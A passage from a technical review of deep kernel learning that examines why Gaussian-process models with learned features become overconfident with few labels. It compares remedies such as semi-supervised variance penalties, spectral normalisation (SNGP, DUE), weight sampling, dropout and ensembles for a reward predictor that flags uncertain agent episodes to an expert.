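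|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | −499 (3.27) | −1.78 (0.28) | −6.72 (4.21) |
| Imitating the guide only | −2.51 (3.32) | −1.23 (0.72) | −3.03 (5.02) |
| Both | −2.49 (3.03) | −0.50 (0.32) | −2.93 (4.58) |

*Test log-likelihood, with RMSE in brackets.*

The predictive objective had the lowest error on Energy and Concrete, but the worst log-likelihood on all three datasets. On Boston, its log-likelihood was about as bad as that of standard DKL, which scored −553 in the main experiment. This is the closest available test of the warning from Lotfi and colleagues, and it supports them. Predicting held-out labels doesn't prevent overconfidence if training can keep adjusting the network until those predictions succeed.

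Guided training adds little computing time. With 50 labelled images, each step took 0.07 seconds instead of 0.06, and computing the guide's kernel beforehand took about five seconds. The need for tuning may be a bigger problem. For CIFAR-10, Achituve and colleagues set aside 5,000 labelled images to choose each method's settings, a hundred times as many as in the smallest training set. A user with forty scored episodes has too few to set any aside and would probably have to keep the default of $\beta = 1$. The default worked better than the one other value the researchers tried on the small CIFAR-10 sets, but they used 1.2 on Buzz and CTSlice.

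### Lowering the variance on unlabelled inputs

A reward predictor has thousands of unscored episodes, which neither of the previous objectives uses. Jean, Xie and Ermon (2018), in *Semi-supervised Deep Kernel Learning*, add them to the loss through their predictive variance:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\log p(\mathbf{y} \mid X) + \frac{\alpha}{U}\sum_{j=1}^{U} v(x_j)$$

Here $N$ and $U$ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled inputs, $v(x_j)$ is the predictive variance for unlabelled input $x_j$, and $\alpha$ is a weight. The second term favours features that place unlabelled inputs near labelled ones. Jean and colleagues argue that this discourages the network from learning features that suit only the labelled examples. If two episodes differ only in a detail that does not affect the score, such as lighting, a network that learns to ignore that detail should predict better.

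They compared this method with standard DKL on eight regression datasets, using RMSE as the measure.

| Dataset | Reduction in RMSE, 100 labels | 300 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Skillcraft | 3.44% | 5.97% |
| Parkinsons | −2.51% | 5.97% |
| Elevators | 7.99% | 6.92% |
| Protein | −3.34% | 1.23% |
| Blog | 5.65% | 5.34% |
| CTSlice | −22.48% | 5.64% |
| Buzz | 5.59% | 11.33% |
| Electric | 4.96% | −13.93% |
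| Median | 4.20% | 5.81% |

*A negative number means that the error increased.*

The gains were modest, and more consistent when training used 300 labels than when it used 100. Jean and colleagues also applied the method to predicting poverty from satellite images and report an improvement of 15.5% over the best previous method, or a median of 17.9% after adding information about location. These results show that the method can make predictions more accurate, but they do not measure the accuracy of the error bars, which the loss directly narrows on unlabelled inputs.

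### Does this remove the warning?

The variance formula does not contain the unlabelled episode's true score, so the second term can fall without the prediction becoming more accurate. The first term depends only on labelled episodes, so it does not directly penalize changes to the features of unlabelled ones.

The expert would score the fifth episode −1. The kernel has grouped the other four by score, and the network initially places the fifth far from both groups, so the model predicts 0, with a variance of 0.50 for the true value. If training moves the episode next to either group, the variance falls to 0.0025. The prediction becomes −0.995 if that group is C and D, which is almost correct, but 0.995 if it is A and B. The loss improves by the same amount in both cases.

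A network can't usually move one episode without affecting others, so real training would not always go this far. Jean and colleagues also show that their loss is equivalent to adding a constraint to Bayesian inference. Under that interpretation, low variance on the unlabelled inputs is partly the modeller's assumption rather than something learned from the labels. The assumption is reasonable if the scored episodes cover every kind of behaviour in the collection, but harmful if some unscored episodes contain a new kind of failure, because making those episodes look familiar directly lowers the loss.

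This is a serious problem for a reward predictor, since the unlabelled inputs in the loss would normally be the same episodes whose scores the expert wants to estimate. Jean and colleagues tested on separate inputs, although their theory covers both cases. The results here don't measure how many warnings the method would suppress, but the loss is a good reason not to use the method's variance to decide which episodes an expert should check. A user could still take estimates from the method and warnings from a separate model.

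### Newer objectives

Matias, Mattos and colleagues (2024) also try to prevent deep kernels from learning spurious correlations. In *Amortized Variational Deep Kernel Learning*, they change how an approximate GP sets its inducing points. These are free parameters in standard DKL, but here a second network, which shares parameters with the feature extractor, computes them from the inputs. They say that this ties the ELBO's fit term to its complexity penalty, so that the fit term cannot dominate training.

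Their diagnosis differs from that of Ober and colleagues, who blamed the complexity penalty for over-correlation. But Zhao and colleagues describe the method as a way to reduce over-correlation, and the two accounts may describe the same symptom. Matias and colleagues report that the method consistently outperformed DKL and standard GPs on tabular data, and improved both accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. These reported results make it a plausible candidate for reward prediction, but they do not show how it performs with a few dozen labels.

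*Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2024) studies a related model that has no network weights and directly learns matrices of similarities between examples. The training objective includes a KL penalty that keeps each layer's matrix close to the one implied by the layer before, and random noise is added to the matrices during training. The learned matrices tended to become closer to singular as training continued, as one would expect if the model were making examples more alike, and the noise reduced this tendency. With faster arithmetic that allowed longer training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 92.7% to 94.5%. This result is for classification with tens of thousands of labelled images, so it is weak evidence about error bars for a small set of scores.

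### What the objectives require

With forty scored episodes, the CLML as Lotfi and colleagues used it would predict four scores from the other 36. With so few predicted scores, the result could depend heavily on which four they are, although training can average over several orderings. Guided training would predict twenty scores from the other twenty and change the split at every step. Both methods use all forty scores to make their final predictions. But every score has also influenced training, so none are left to check the finished predictor.

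Guided training also needs a kernel that measures similarity between recordings well. Infinite-width kernels exist for convolutional networks, which suit images, and for recurrent networks, which suit sequences, but Achituve and colleagues did not test recordings of an agent's behaviour. For CIFAR-10, they replaced the guide with one based on a shallower network. With 800 labels, the guide's accuracy fell from 38.73% to 36.34%, while that of guided DKL fell only from 49.75% to 49.34%. The method can therefore work with a somewhat weaker guide. But if the guide is confident about the wrong episodes, the KL term would encourage the deep kernel to be confident about them too.

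The KL term does not use a label, so in principle it could also apply to unscored episodes. It would then penalize the deep kernel for confident predictions on episodes where the guide's uncertainty is high, which is the opposite of what the loss from Jean and colleagues does. Achituve and colleagues used the term only on labelled examples, so this use would need testing.

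## Does forcing the network to preserve distances help?

Even with a new training objective, the network can still place any episode anywhere in feature space. Another remedy restricts the network so that clearly different recordings must keep different features. The best-known version, DUE, detected unfamiliar images well and flagged many of its worst errors on a medical dataset. But neither test isolates the effect of the restriction, and a restriction tight enough to prevent accidental groupings may also prevent useful ones.

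### The bi-Lipschitz constraint

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, ask the feature extractor to satisfy this inequality for every pair of inputs:

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \;\le\; \|g_\phi(x) - g_\phi(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\, d(x, x')$$

Here $d$ is a distance between inputs, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are positive constants. The left side prevents feature collapse. If $L_1$ is 0.5, two recordings 10 units apart must have features at least 5 units apart. The right side prevents small changes, such as camera noise, from moving a recording far in feature space, so the GP can still generalise between similar recordings.

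The ratio $L_2/L_1$ matters more than either constant, because the GP's length scale can cancel any uniform change in distances. At a ratio of 1, the network can only rescale distances, and DKL becomes an ordinary GP on the raw inputs. Higher ratios let the network bring some pairs of episodes closer together relative to others.

In the earlier example with alternating scores, an ordinary GP could not lower its loss below 0, while a network free to group the four episodes by score could reach $-5.30$. A moderate ratio of 10 still permits distances between the episodes that give a loss of $-2.86$, so the constraint reduces the benefit of grouping them by score but does not remove it.

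### Residual connections and spectral normalisation

Networks do not satisfy the inequality automatically. The usual method starts with residual layers, which add a correction $r(h)$ to their input $h$. Suppose the correction never stretches a distance by more than a factor of $c$. The two inputs to a layer then end up at least $1 - c$ and at most $1 + c$ times as far apart as before:

$$(1-c)\,\|h_1 - h_2\| \;\le\; \|h_1 + r(h_1) - h_2 - r(h_2)\| \;\le\; (1+c)\,\|h_1 - h_2\|$$

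Spectral normalisation is meant to keep $r$ within this limit. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes the original technique, which divides each matrix by this norm so that the layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 1. To impose a different limit $c$, training scales a matrix down whenever its norm exceeds $c$. Common activation functions such as ReLU do not stretch distances, so the limit still holds after they are applied.

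Over several layers the factors multiply. For three residual layers they give the following bounds.

| Limit $c$ per layer | Lower bound $L_1$ | Upper bound $L_2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.729 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 3.38 | 27 |
| 0.95 | 0.000125 | 7.41 | 59,319 |
| 3 | none | 64 | none |

*These are worst cases. A trained network may preserve distances much better.*

If the limit is 1 or more, the lower bound disappears, because the correction could be $-h$, which would cancel the input and give every episode the same features.

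Real networks also depart from the derivation. Software estimates the spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction of greatest stretching. If it stops early, the estimate is too low and the layer stretches more than intended. *Quantum Orthogonal Separable Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) derives that the bounds for residual layers hold only while the true stretching factor stays below 1. With a limit of 0.95, an estimate 5% too low is enough to lose the lower bound. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) notes that, for convolutions, some implementations measure the norm of a reshaped weight matrix, which differs from the norm of the full operation.

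Batch normalisation, which many image networks apply between layers, can undo the limit on the weights. It divides each channel of a layer's output by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned scale $\gamma$, so it stretches distances by up to

$$\max_i \left|\frac{\gamma_i}{\sqrt{\text{Var}_i}}\right|$$

Van Amersfoort and colleagues found values of up to about 12 in ordinary trained networks, with 95% of channels above 1. They therefore also reduce $\gamma$, which keeps the upper bound finite for the whole network.

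Downsampling layers break the guarantee that the network preserves distances. A layer that averages blocks of four pixels gives the same output for many different images. A reward predictor would have the same problem if its network averaged over time, since two recordings with the same frames in a different order could receive identical features. Any network that turns a long recording into a short list of numbers has to discard some differences. Liu and colleagues argue that distances can be approximately preserved even when the dimension is greatly reduced, but spectral normalisation does not ensure this.

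### SNGP and DUE

Liu and colleagues combined spectral normalisation with an approximate GP in the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). It uses a linear model on a fixed set of random cosine functions of the features instead of inducing points, and approximates the uncertainty in the linear model's weights with a Gaussian. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) tested the two parts separately on the two-moons data in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*. The network was confident far from the data when it had only spectral normalisation or only the GP output layer, but not when it had both.

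A 2026 review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still counts SNGP among the strongest methods that need only one network. But SNGP's cosine approximation can make it overconfident in gaps between the data when the dataset is large. When van Amersfoort and colleagues increased the training set from a thousand points to a million, SNGP became almost as certain in a gap as on the data themselves. This problem would not affect a reward predictor trained on forty labels.

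Van Amersfoort and colleagues kept the network restrictions but returned to inducing points. Their model, Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE), trains as follows:

1. Pass 1,000 random training inputs through the network and sort their features into clusters.
2. Use the cluster centres as the initial inducing points, and the average distance between features as the initial length scale.
3. For each small batch, scale the weights back to the limit, compute the ELBO, and update the network, the inducing points and the GP's parameters together.

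DUE therefore has the same objective as standard DKL, so training still pushes the network to correlate training examples. DUE changes only the network's ability to do so. The method needs no pretraining and adds little training time. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the data took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for an ordinary classifier.

They considered two other ways to impose the constraint. One penalizes the network's gradient for departing from a fixed value, but this is slow and sensitive to the penalty's weight in the loss. The other builds the network from reversible layers, which can guarantee both bounds but require much more memory and can be difficult to train.

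### Recognising unfamiliar images

Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tested constrained models on the earlier task of telling CIFAR-10 images from SVHN house numbers. The table shows the AUROC, the share of image pairs ranked correctly. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Network | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic variational DKL, unconstrained | VGG-19 | 0.498 | 93.6% |
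| Stochastic variational DKL, constrained | Wide residual | 0.959 | 95.7% |
| GPDNN, an earlier DKL design, unconstrained | VGG-19 | 0.876 | 93.7% |
| DUE | Wide residual | 0.958 | 95.6% |
| SNGP | Wide residual | 0.940 | 96.0% |
| Ordinary classifier | Wide residual | 0.932 | 96.2% |
| Five ordinary classifiers averaged | Wide residual | 0.967 | 96.6% |

The improvement from 0.498 to 0.959 is not clear evidence for the constraint, because the two models used different architectures. The unconstrained model used VGG-19, which has no residual connections, while the constrained one used a wide residual network. An ordinary classifier on the wide residual network reached 0.932 with neither a GP nor a constraint, so the architecture may account for much of the difference. There is no comparison with a deep kernel on the same wide residual network without spectral normalisation.

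The bi-Lipschitz inequality also doesn't explain DUE's result. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the lowest limit that did not noticeably reduce accuracy, which was about 3 on CIFAR-10. With a limit above 1, the derivation gives no lower bound, so the network could still collapse its features, though spectral normalisation may have made this less likely.

### Deferring uncertain medical cases

DUE's medical experiment resembles reward prediction more closely because it is a regression task in which the model passes doubtful cases to an expert. The data cover about 750 cases from the Infant Health and Development Program. DUE predicts each case's outcome with and without treatment and takes the difference as the estimated effect. The dataset includes the true effect, so van Amersfoort and colleagues could measure the error exactly. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different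 splits.

DUE's RMSE was 0.91 when a random 10% of cases were deferred and 0.48 when the 10% with the highest predictive variance were deferred. If both figures came from the same test set, those high-variance cases would account for about three quarters of the total squared error. RMSE fell less for an average of five neural networks, from 1.14 to 0.76, and for an earlier DKL method, from 1.74 to 1.34.

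In a harder version, the test cases differed systematically from the training cases and the model deferred half of them. DUE again had the lowest final error, 1.05, compared with 1.63 when it deferred cases at random. A network that estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off units reduced its error by a larger proportion, from 2.2 to 1.2, so DUE's lead here came more from its accuracy than from better uncertainty estimates.

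The experiment is encouraging because it shows that a constrained deep kernel can give useful warnings. However, it does not include DUE without the constraint, so it does not show that the constraint produced them. The limit was 0.95 on all layers of a three-layer network, which by the calculation above permits an enormous ratio. Each run also used 27% of the data, about 200 labelled cases, to choose when to stop training, and early stopping can itself prevent overfitting. At the same rate, an expert who has scored only forty episodes would have about eleven for choosing when to stop.

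### Tests by other researchers

Achituve and colleagues compared DUE with standard DKL on the same wide residual network, which separates the effect of the constraint from that of the architecture. They tried 50 to 800 labelled images and then the full datasets, and report that DUE was often equivalent to standard DKL. On all of CIFAR-10, both methods had a test log-likelihood of $-0.19$ and an accuracy of about 95.5%. On CIFAR-100, DUE's log-likelihood was slightly worse, at $-0.98$ compared with $-0.94$ for standard DKL.

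These tests used familiar kinds of images, while DUE is mainly meant to recognise unfamiliar ones, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other. But the tests are directly relevant to reward prediction, because standard DKL trained with few labels was already overconfident about ordinary test images. A constraint that often made no difference cannot be relied on to correct that overconfidence.

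In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested whether higher uncertainty indicates a wrong prediction, which is closer to the expert's question. They trained classifiers on clean images and tested them on images with blur, noise and other corruptions. In pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction on corrupted CIFAR-10, SNGP gave the wrong one more uncertainty 83.3% of the time, compared with 78.2% for an ordinary classifier and 85.0% for an average of several networks. The figure was only 67.3% for DDU, which also uses spectral normalisation but measures uncertainty by how unusual the features are. An input can be unusual and still easy to predict, so preserving distances is not enough to identify errors.

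The paper concludes that SNGP consistently beat the ordinary classifier, but its results for simulated driving scenes are less clear, since SNGP scored 0.853 and the ordinary classifier 0.854. The paper left out DUE because it was expected to add little to the results for SNGP.

They also varied the strength of the constraint and found no reliable relation with the quality of the uncertainty estimates. They suggest this is because the constraint preserves Euclidean distance between inputs, which means little for images.

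### Distances between recordings

The same objection applies to recordings of episodes. The theory behind SNGP assumes a distance that reflects meaningful differences, but spectral normalisation works with the distance between raw inputs. Suppose two recordings show a robot picking up a cup, but in the second it does so half a second later, and the two are 10 units apart. A third recording is identical to the first except that the robot drops the cup at the very end, and it is only 1 unit from the first. An expert would give the first two recordings similar scores and the third a much lower one.

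If the network preserved these distances exactly, a GP that gave the two successes a correlation of 0.9 would give the first success and the dropped cup a correlation of 0.999. It would then confidently predict a high score for the failure, so preserving distances can cause the kind of error it is meant to prevent.

The network needs a ratio $L_2/L_1$ of at least 47 to give the two successes a correlation of 0.9 and the first success and the failure a correlation of 0.1. But in the example with alternating scores, a ratio of about 9 allows correlations of 0.9 within accidental groups and 0.1 between them. No single limit separates useful groupings from accidental ones, because the constraint depends on how far apart the recordings are, not on why the expert scored them differently. An input representation that already placed recordings with similar outcomes close together could ease this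 conflict.

### Tight limits in recent regression work

*Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* provides the clearest evidence that spectral normalisation can help a deep kernel in regression. The paper tests a model that predicts many related quantities at once, with and without spectral normalisation. On the smallest dataset, which has about 1,500 training values of brain activity from seven electrodes, the average test log-likelihood over ten runs was $-0.81$ with normalisation and $-4.11$ without it. Normalisation also gave the higher average on four larger tests, covering a robot arm and climate data, though the gain was sometimes small.

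The best limit was 0.005 for the brain data and 1.0 for the robot arm, a 200-fold difference. With about five layers, a limit of 0.005 keeps the ratio $L_2/L_1$ below about 1.05, so the residual layers barely change the distances. Removing the network gave a log-likelihood of $-1.15$, much better than leaving it unconstrained. Most of the benefit on the smallest dataset therefore came from preventing the network from doing much. Results for different limits overlapped across runs, so 0.005 may not be the true optimum. The model could also adapt through a set of learned variables for each electrode.

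The right limit for a reward predictor depends on the dataset, and forty scored episodes give little basis for choosing it. A very tight limit is safer, but it leaves the deep kernel close to the plain GP, which struggles with long recordings.

Jimenez and Katzfuss take features from an earlier layer of an already trained network, before the features collapse, so they don't have to choose a limit. At each layer, they measure the share of the features' total variation that lies within classes, and treat a share below 0.2 as a sign of collapse. From the remaining layers, they choose the one whose features best separate the classes, compress its output and fit a GP or another probabilistic model to it. They report that this performs as well as or better than methods that retrain with spectral normalisation, including on networks without residual connections.

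Their procedure needs class labels, so it does not apply directly to numerical scores. They point to a counterpart for regression, the deep Vecchia ensemble, which builds a model on every intermediate layer and combines the predictions. Both methods depend on the network having at least one layer with useful features. If the network's only training data were forty scores, the early layers might preserve the differences between episodes without showing which of them affect the reward.

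## Does treating the network's weights as uncertain help?

The objectives and constraints above all produce a single network, and the GP then treats that network's features as correct. A Bayesian alternative keeps many networks that are consistent with the scores and averages their predictions. On a small test problem this removed DKL's overconfidence, and with only a few dozen labels it may require little enough computation to do properly. However, it can flag an error only if some of the networks don't make it.

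### Averaging over networks

Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights together with the GP's own parameters. Ordinary training looks for the single $\theta$ with the highest marginal likelihood. A fully Bayesian treatment starts from a prior distribution $p(\theta)$ and uses the scored episodes $\mathcal{D}$ to update it:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathbf{y} \mid X, \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

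The prediction for a new score is an average over this posterior distribution, which in practice means an average over $T$ samples from it:

$$p(y_* \mid x_*, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_* \mid x_*, \mathcal{D}, \theta_t)$$

If sample $t$ predicts a mean $\mu_t$ and a variance $v_t$, including noise, and $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the means, the variance of the averaged prediction is

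$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu_t - \bar{\mu})^2$$

The first term is the average of the networks' own variances. The second measures how much their predictions disagree, so it is always zero for a single network.

In the four-episode example, suppose one network groups the episodes by whether the robot is holding the cup and another groups them by the morning light. Both have the same marginal likelihood. For a fifth episode that the expert would score $-1$, the first predicts $-0.995$ and the second predicts 0.995, each with a standard deviation of 0.086. Ordinary training returns only one of these networks, and the error bar is narrow either way. Averaging their predictive distributions gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.007 + 0.990, or a standard deviation of about 1. The averaged distribution has a narrow peak near each possible score and contributes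 $+0.84$ to the test log-likelihood, compared with $-265.6$ for the second network alone.

The warning weakens as more of the networks agree. The standard deviation is 0.60 when one network in ten disagrees with the rest, and 0.22 when one in a hundred does.

Averaging also changes which networks influence the predictions. Optimisation finds the highest peak it can, however narrow, while the posterior weighs each group of networks by its marginal likelihood and its share of the prior. Networks that merge the episodes exactly need precise weights, so they may be rare under the prior. But with forty episodes, grouping by score raised the probability density by a factor of more than $10^{62}$, and the networks' rarity may not offset this. Most samples could therefore still group the scored episodes by score, and the protection would come from their disagreement about new episodes.

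### Sampling the weights

Ober and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to test full averaging on their one-input problem. HMC repeatedly gives the parameters a random push, follows the gradient for several steps, and accepts or rejects the new position so that the samples follow the posterior. The researchers gave each weight a normal prior with variance 1, discarded the first 10,000 samples and kept every tenth of the next 1,000, which left 100 networks.

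The averaged model no longer produced a jagged fit, and it was confident near the data and uncertain outside its range. It also showed no overfitting on the smaller subsample, where ordinary DKL had done even worse than on the full data. Because the kernel and the data were the same, this is the most direct evidence that the failure comes from choosing a single network. However, the evidence consists of two plots, with no test log-likelihood. The averaged model may also have been too uncertain outside the data, since its error bars there were wider than those of the plain GP, whose kernel the paper describes as matching the ground truth.

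HMC needs the gradient over the whole dataset at every step, which took too much computation for the image experiments. Ober and colleagues instead used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to small-batch gradients so that the weights keep moving through the posterior instead of converging. They started from trained networks, ran SGLD for 100 passes through the data, and then saved the weights on every other pass for another 100 passes, which gave 50 samples.

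| | Plain network | Sampled plain network | Deep kernel | Sampled deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, RMSE | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Faces, test log-likelihood | −53.72 | 0.39 | −4.74 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 79% | 79% | 79% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10, test log-likelihood | −2.30 | −1.89 | −1.13 | −1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, log-likelihood on misclassified images | −9.48 | −8.78 | −5.24 | −4.94 |
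| CIFAR-10, calibration error | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

*All models used batches of 100 without data augmentation. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.*

Ober and colleagues conclude that a fully Bayesian deep kernel combines the benefits of neural networks and GPs. The sampled deep kernel had the best log-likelihood on both datasets, but sampling and the GP contributed unequally. Sampling accounts for nearly all the improvement on faces, where the sampled plain network did about as well without a GP. A frozen network with five features had also reached 0.37 there without sampling. On CIFAR-10, the GP accounts for nearly all the improvement, because the unsampled deep kernel was already far ahead of the sampled plain network.

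Ober and colleagues acknowledge that SGLD is also a rougher approximation than HMC. Each run starts from one trained network, so its samples may all resemble that network and miss very different ones that also fit the labels.

### Dropout

An approximation that needs less compute uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time and averages the results of several passes, each through a slightly different network. This is equivalent to fitting a simple approximate posterior over the weights by maximising an ELBO.

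In *Calibrating Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes*, Tran, Bonilla and colleagues (2018) applied the method to image classifiers that combine a convolutional network with a GP. They first tested three existing combinations on CIFAR-100. Two, including the batch-trained version of DKL, were overconfident, and the third was underconfident. They then approximated the GP with a linear model on random features, which let them apply dropout to the GP and the network together, switching off each unit with 50% probability.

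Their model was much better calibrated than the earlier combinations, but only about as well as an ordinary convolutional network with Monte Carlo dropout. One of the earlier combinations also became better calibrated when they added dropout to its network. Both results suggest that treating the network's weights as uncertain mattered more than the GP. The comparison may exaggerate the model's advantage over the earlier combinations, because all the models trained on batches of 1,000, and larger batches made DKL more overconfident in the 2021 experiments.

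Dropout is attractive for a reward predictor mainly because it needs few code changes. Its weakness is that the user sets the dropout rate in advance, so the labels can affect how much the predictions vary only by changing the weights. Forty scores are too few to test whether the rate was suitable.

### Uncertain features

Liu, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Latent-Variable Kernel Learning* (a different group from the one that developed SNGP), make the features uncertain instead of the weights. Their network outputs a mean and a variance for each input's features $\mathbf{z}$, and the GP averages over the resulting distribution $q(\mathbf{z} \mid x)$. The training objective is

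$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{f})\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(q(\mathbf{z} \mid x) \,\|\, p(\mathbf{z} \mid x)\right) - \text{KL}\left(q(\mathbf{u}) \,\|\, p(\mathbf{u})\right)$$

Standard DKL lacks the middle term, which grows without limit as the variance of the features approaches zero and so penalizes the network for placing an episode at an exact point.

Liu, Ong and colleagues prove that the obvious choice of prior $p(\mathbf{z} \mid x)$, the same standard normal distribution for every input, can make the model useless. Early in training, the network can remove the penalty by giving every input exactly that distribution. The expected kernel value is then the same for every pair of inputs, so the GP predicts a constant and training can adjust only its variance. They avoid this by centring the prior for each input on the input itself. With $\beta = 1$ the model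 then behaves much like an ordinary GP, and as $\beta$ approaches 0 it becomes standard DKL.

| Dataset | Training examples | Plain GP | DKL | Uncertain features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 456 | −0.48 (0.38) | −48.67 (0.47) | −0.38 (0.35) |
| Concrete | 927 | −0.38 (0.36) | −1.79 (0.35) | −0.33 (0.34) |
| Wine | 1,440 | −1.17 (0.78) | −4.19 (0.94) | −1.17 (0.78) |
| Kin40K | 36,000 | −0.17 (0.28) | −0.90 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.11) |
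| Protein | 41,157 | −1.08 (0.71) | −0.98 (0.65) | −0.93 (0.61) |

*Test log-likelihood, with RMSE in brackets. The last column uses $\beta = 1$ for the first three datasets and 0.01 for the others.*

These results show DKL's overconfidence on small datasets a year before the 2021 papers. On Boston, the model began to overfit after about 200 training steps, and its variances were severely too small after 500. Uncertain features prevented this, but mostly by keeping the model close to a plain GP. On the wine data the two were almost identical. The clear gains over the GP came on the larger datasets, where a smaller $\beta$ gave the network more freedom. (Several DKL runs on Kin40K failed outright, which exaggerates the gap there.)

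Centring the prior on the input also brings back the problem that raw distances between recordings may not reflect their scores. Liu, Ong and colleagues suggest centring the prior on a simple linear compression of the raw data when the network has fewer features than inputs, but this would not necessarily solve the problem.

### Ensembles of deep kernels

The simplest substitute for sampling is an ensemble, which trains several deep kernels from different random starting weights and averages their predictions. DKL's instability helps here because separate runs often fit the same labels in different ways. Each member is still overconfident, so only disagreement between members can indicate that a prediction is unreliable.

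In *Active learning in open experimental environments*, Ziatdinov, Liu and Kalinin (2022) compared a single deep kernel, ensembles and HMC on artificial data. The inputs were 1,000 noisy curves, each with one peak, and the target depended on the peak's position and width. They also made a less informative copy of each curve by shifting its peak at random. A model trained on the original curves should be more certain than one trained on the shifted copies, and they counted how often this held across 30 random training sets. HMC was the most reliable, especially with few labels, and ensembles generally did better than a single model.

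They then let each method choose its own measurements, starting with 2% of the data, or about 20 curves, and adding one at a time for 25 steps. The number of curves is close to the number of labels an expert might provide, and a curve is somewhat like a short recording. Both HMC and the ensemble identified the more informative curves, but the ensemble's uncertainty fluctuated more from step to step. The experiment tested whether the models were less certain when they had worse information, but not whether their error bars matched their errors.

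### The cost with forty labels

Much of sampling's reputation for being too slow comes from large datasets. Each HMC sample in the one-input experiment took 20 gradient steps, so the 11,000 samples required 220,000 gradients, 22 times as many as ordinary training. With forty episodes, the GP's matrix calculations take on the order of $40^3 = 64{,}000$ operations per gradient, or 14 billion for the whole run, which an ordinary processor can do in seconds. With 10,000 labels, the same run would take about 220 quadrillion operations.

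The network then accounts for most of the computation. Passing forty episodes forwards and backwards through its 525,000 weights takes roughly 126 million operations. The whole run takes about 28 trillion, which a modern graphics processor could probably finish within an hour. An ensemble of five networks, each trained for 10,000 steps, would need about a quarter as many gradients, so with so few labels it saves less computation than one might expect. These estimates assume that 11,000 samples are enough. A larger network may need many more before its samples represent the posterior, and a network that processes video would need much more computation for each gradient.

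Papers from 2025 often treat only part of the model as uncertain. Zhao and colleagues connect a form of DKL to networks in which only the last layer is Bayesian. *Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks* (2025) applies a similar compromise to materials and chemicals. *Physics-based deep kernel learning for parameter estimation in high dimensional PDEs* (2025) does use HMC, but to estimate the unknown parameters of a differential equation after pretraining the deep kernel. Partial treatments take less computation but may need more tuning. Ober and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks with a Bayesian last layer needed considerable tuning for regression, while fully Bayesian networks often needed much less to reach comparable results. Forty scores leave little data for that tuning.

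### The prior on the weights

A fully Bayesian model replaces some of that tuning with a choice of prior, which can strongly affect the correlation between inputs. Ober et al. and Ziatdinov et al. both used a standard prior that gives every weight a variance of 1. The network from the one-input problem has layers of 100, 50 and 2 units. Ignoring biases, if two positive inputs to this network differ by 1, the prior typically places their features about 50 units apart. Dividing each weight's variance by the number of inputs to its layer reduces the typical distance to 0.7 units. At a length scale of 1, the correlation between the two inputs is practically zero under the first prior and about 0.78 under the second.

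The first prior therefore treats almost all inputs as unrelated until there are labels to show otherwise, which may partly explain the wide error bars in the HMC experiment. The sampler can compensate by choosing a longer length scale, but a few dozen labels provide limited evidence for doing so. A reward predictor with the first prior might flag nearly every episode, while one with the second might trust too many. Ober argues that when a prior favours unsuitable models, the remedy is to improve the prior. That is difficult for network weights, because an expert who knows a lot about robots and cups has no obvious way to express that knowledge as a distribution over half a million numbers.

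### Mistakes that every network shares

Sampling has an advantage when new episodes differ from the scored ones in a way the scores give no information about. Suppose a sensor read zero in all forty scored episodes. The weights attached to it have no effect on the marginal likelihood, so they keep their full prior spread. When the sensor becomes active in a new episode, the sampled networks respond differently from one another and the variance rises. In a single network, weight decay would shrink those weights towards zero, so the sensor would have little or no effect.

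The risk is greater when the scored episodes support a wrong explanation. A change in lighting affects every pixel, while the cup occupies only a few, so networks with random weights probably respond more strongly to the light. If the lighting happened to match the scores, most samples could rely on it and agree on the wrong prediction. Ensembles have the same weakness. If each member independently has a 90% chance of learning the lighting, all members of a five-network ensemble will learn it 59% of the time, and all members of a ten-network ensemble 35%.

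Every sample of the weights makes the mistakes that come from the network's design. For example, a network that averages over time ignores the order of the frames whatever its weights are, so drawing more samples would not reveal the mistakes this causes.

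## Is it safer to learn the features from other data?

Most of the remedies so far still fit the network to the expert's few dozen scores. Another approach is to learn the features from other data, such as unscored recordings or episodes that experts scored for other tasks. The forty new scores are then used only to set the kernel's few parameters. This removes the main cause of overfitting, because fitting the new scores can't change the features. But the features may not suit the new task. In tests on molecules with 32 or 64 labels, a GP made worse predictions with features from some pretrained networks than with a hand-designed description of each molecule.

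### Freezing a pretrained network

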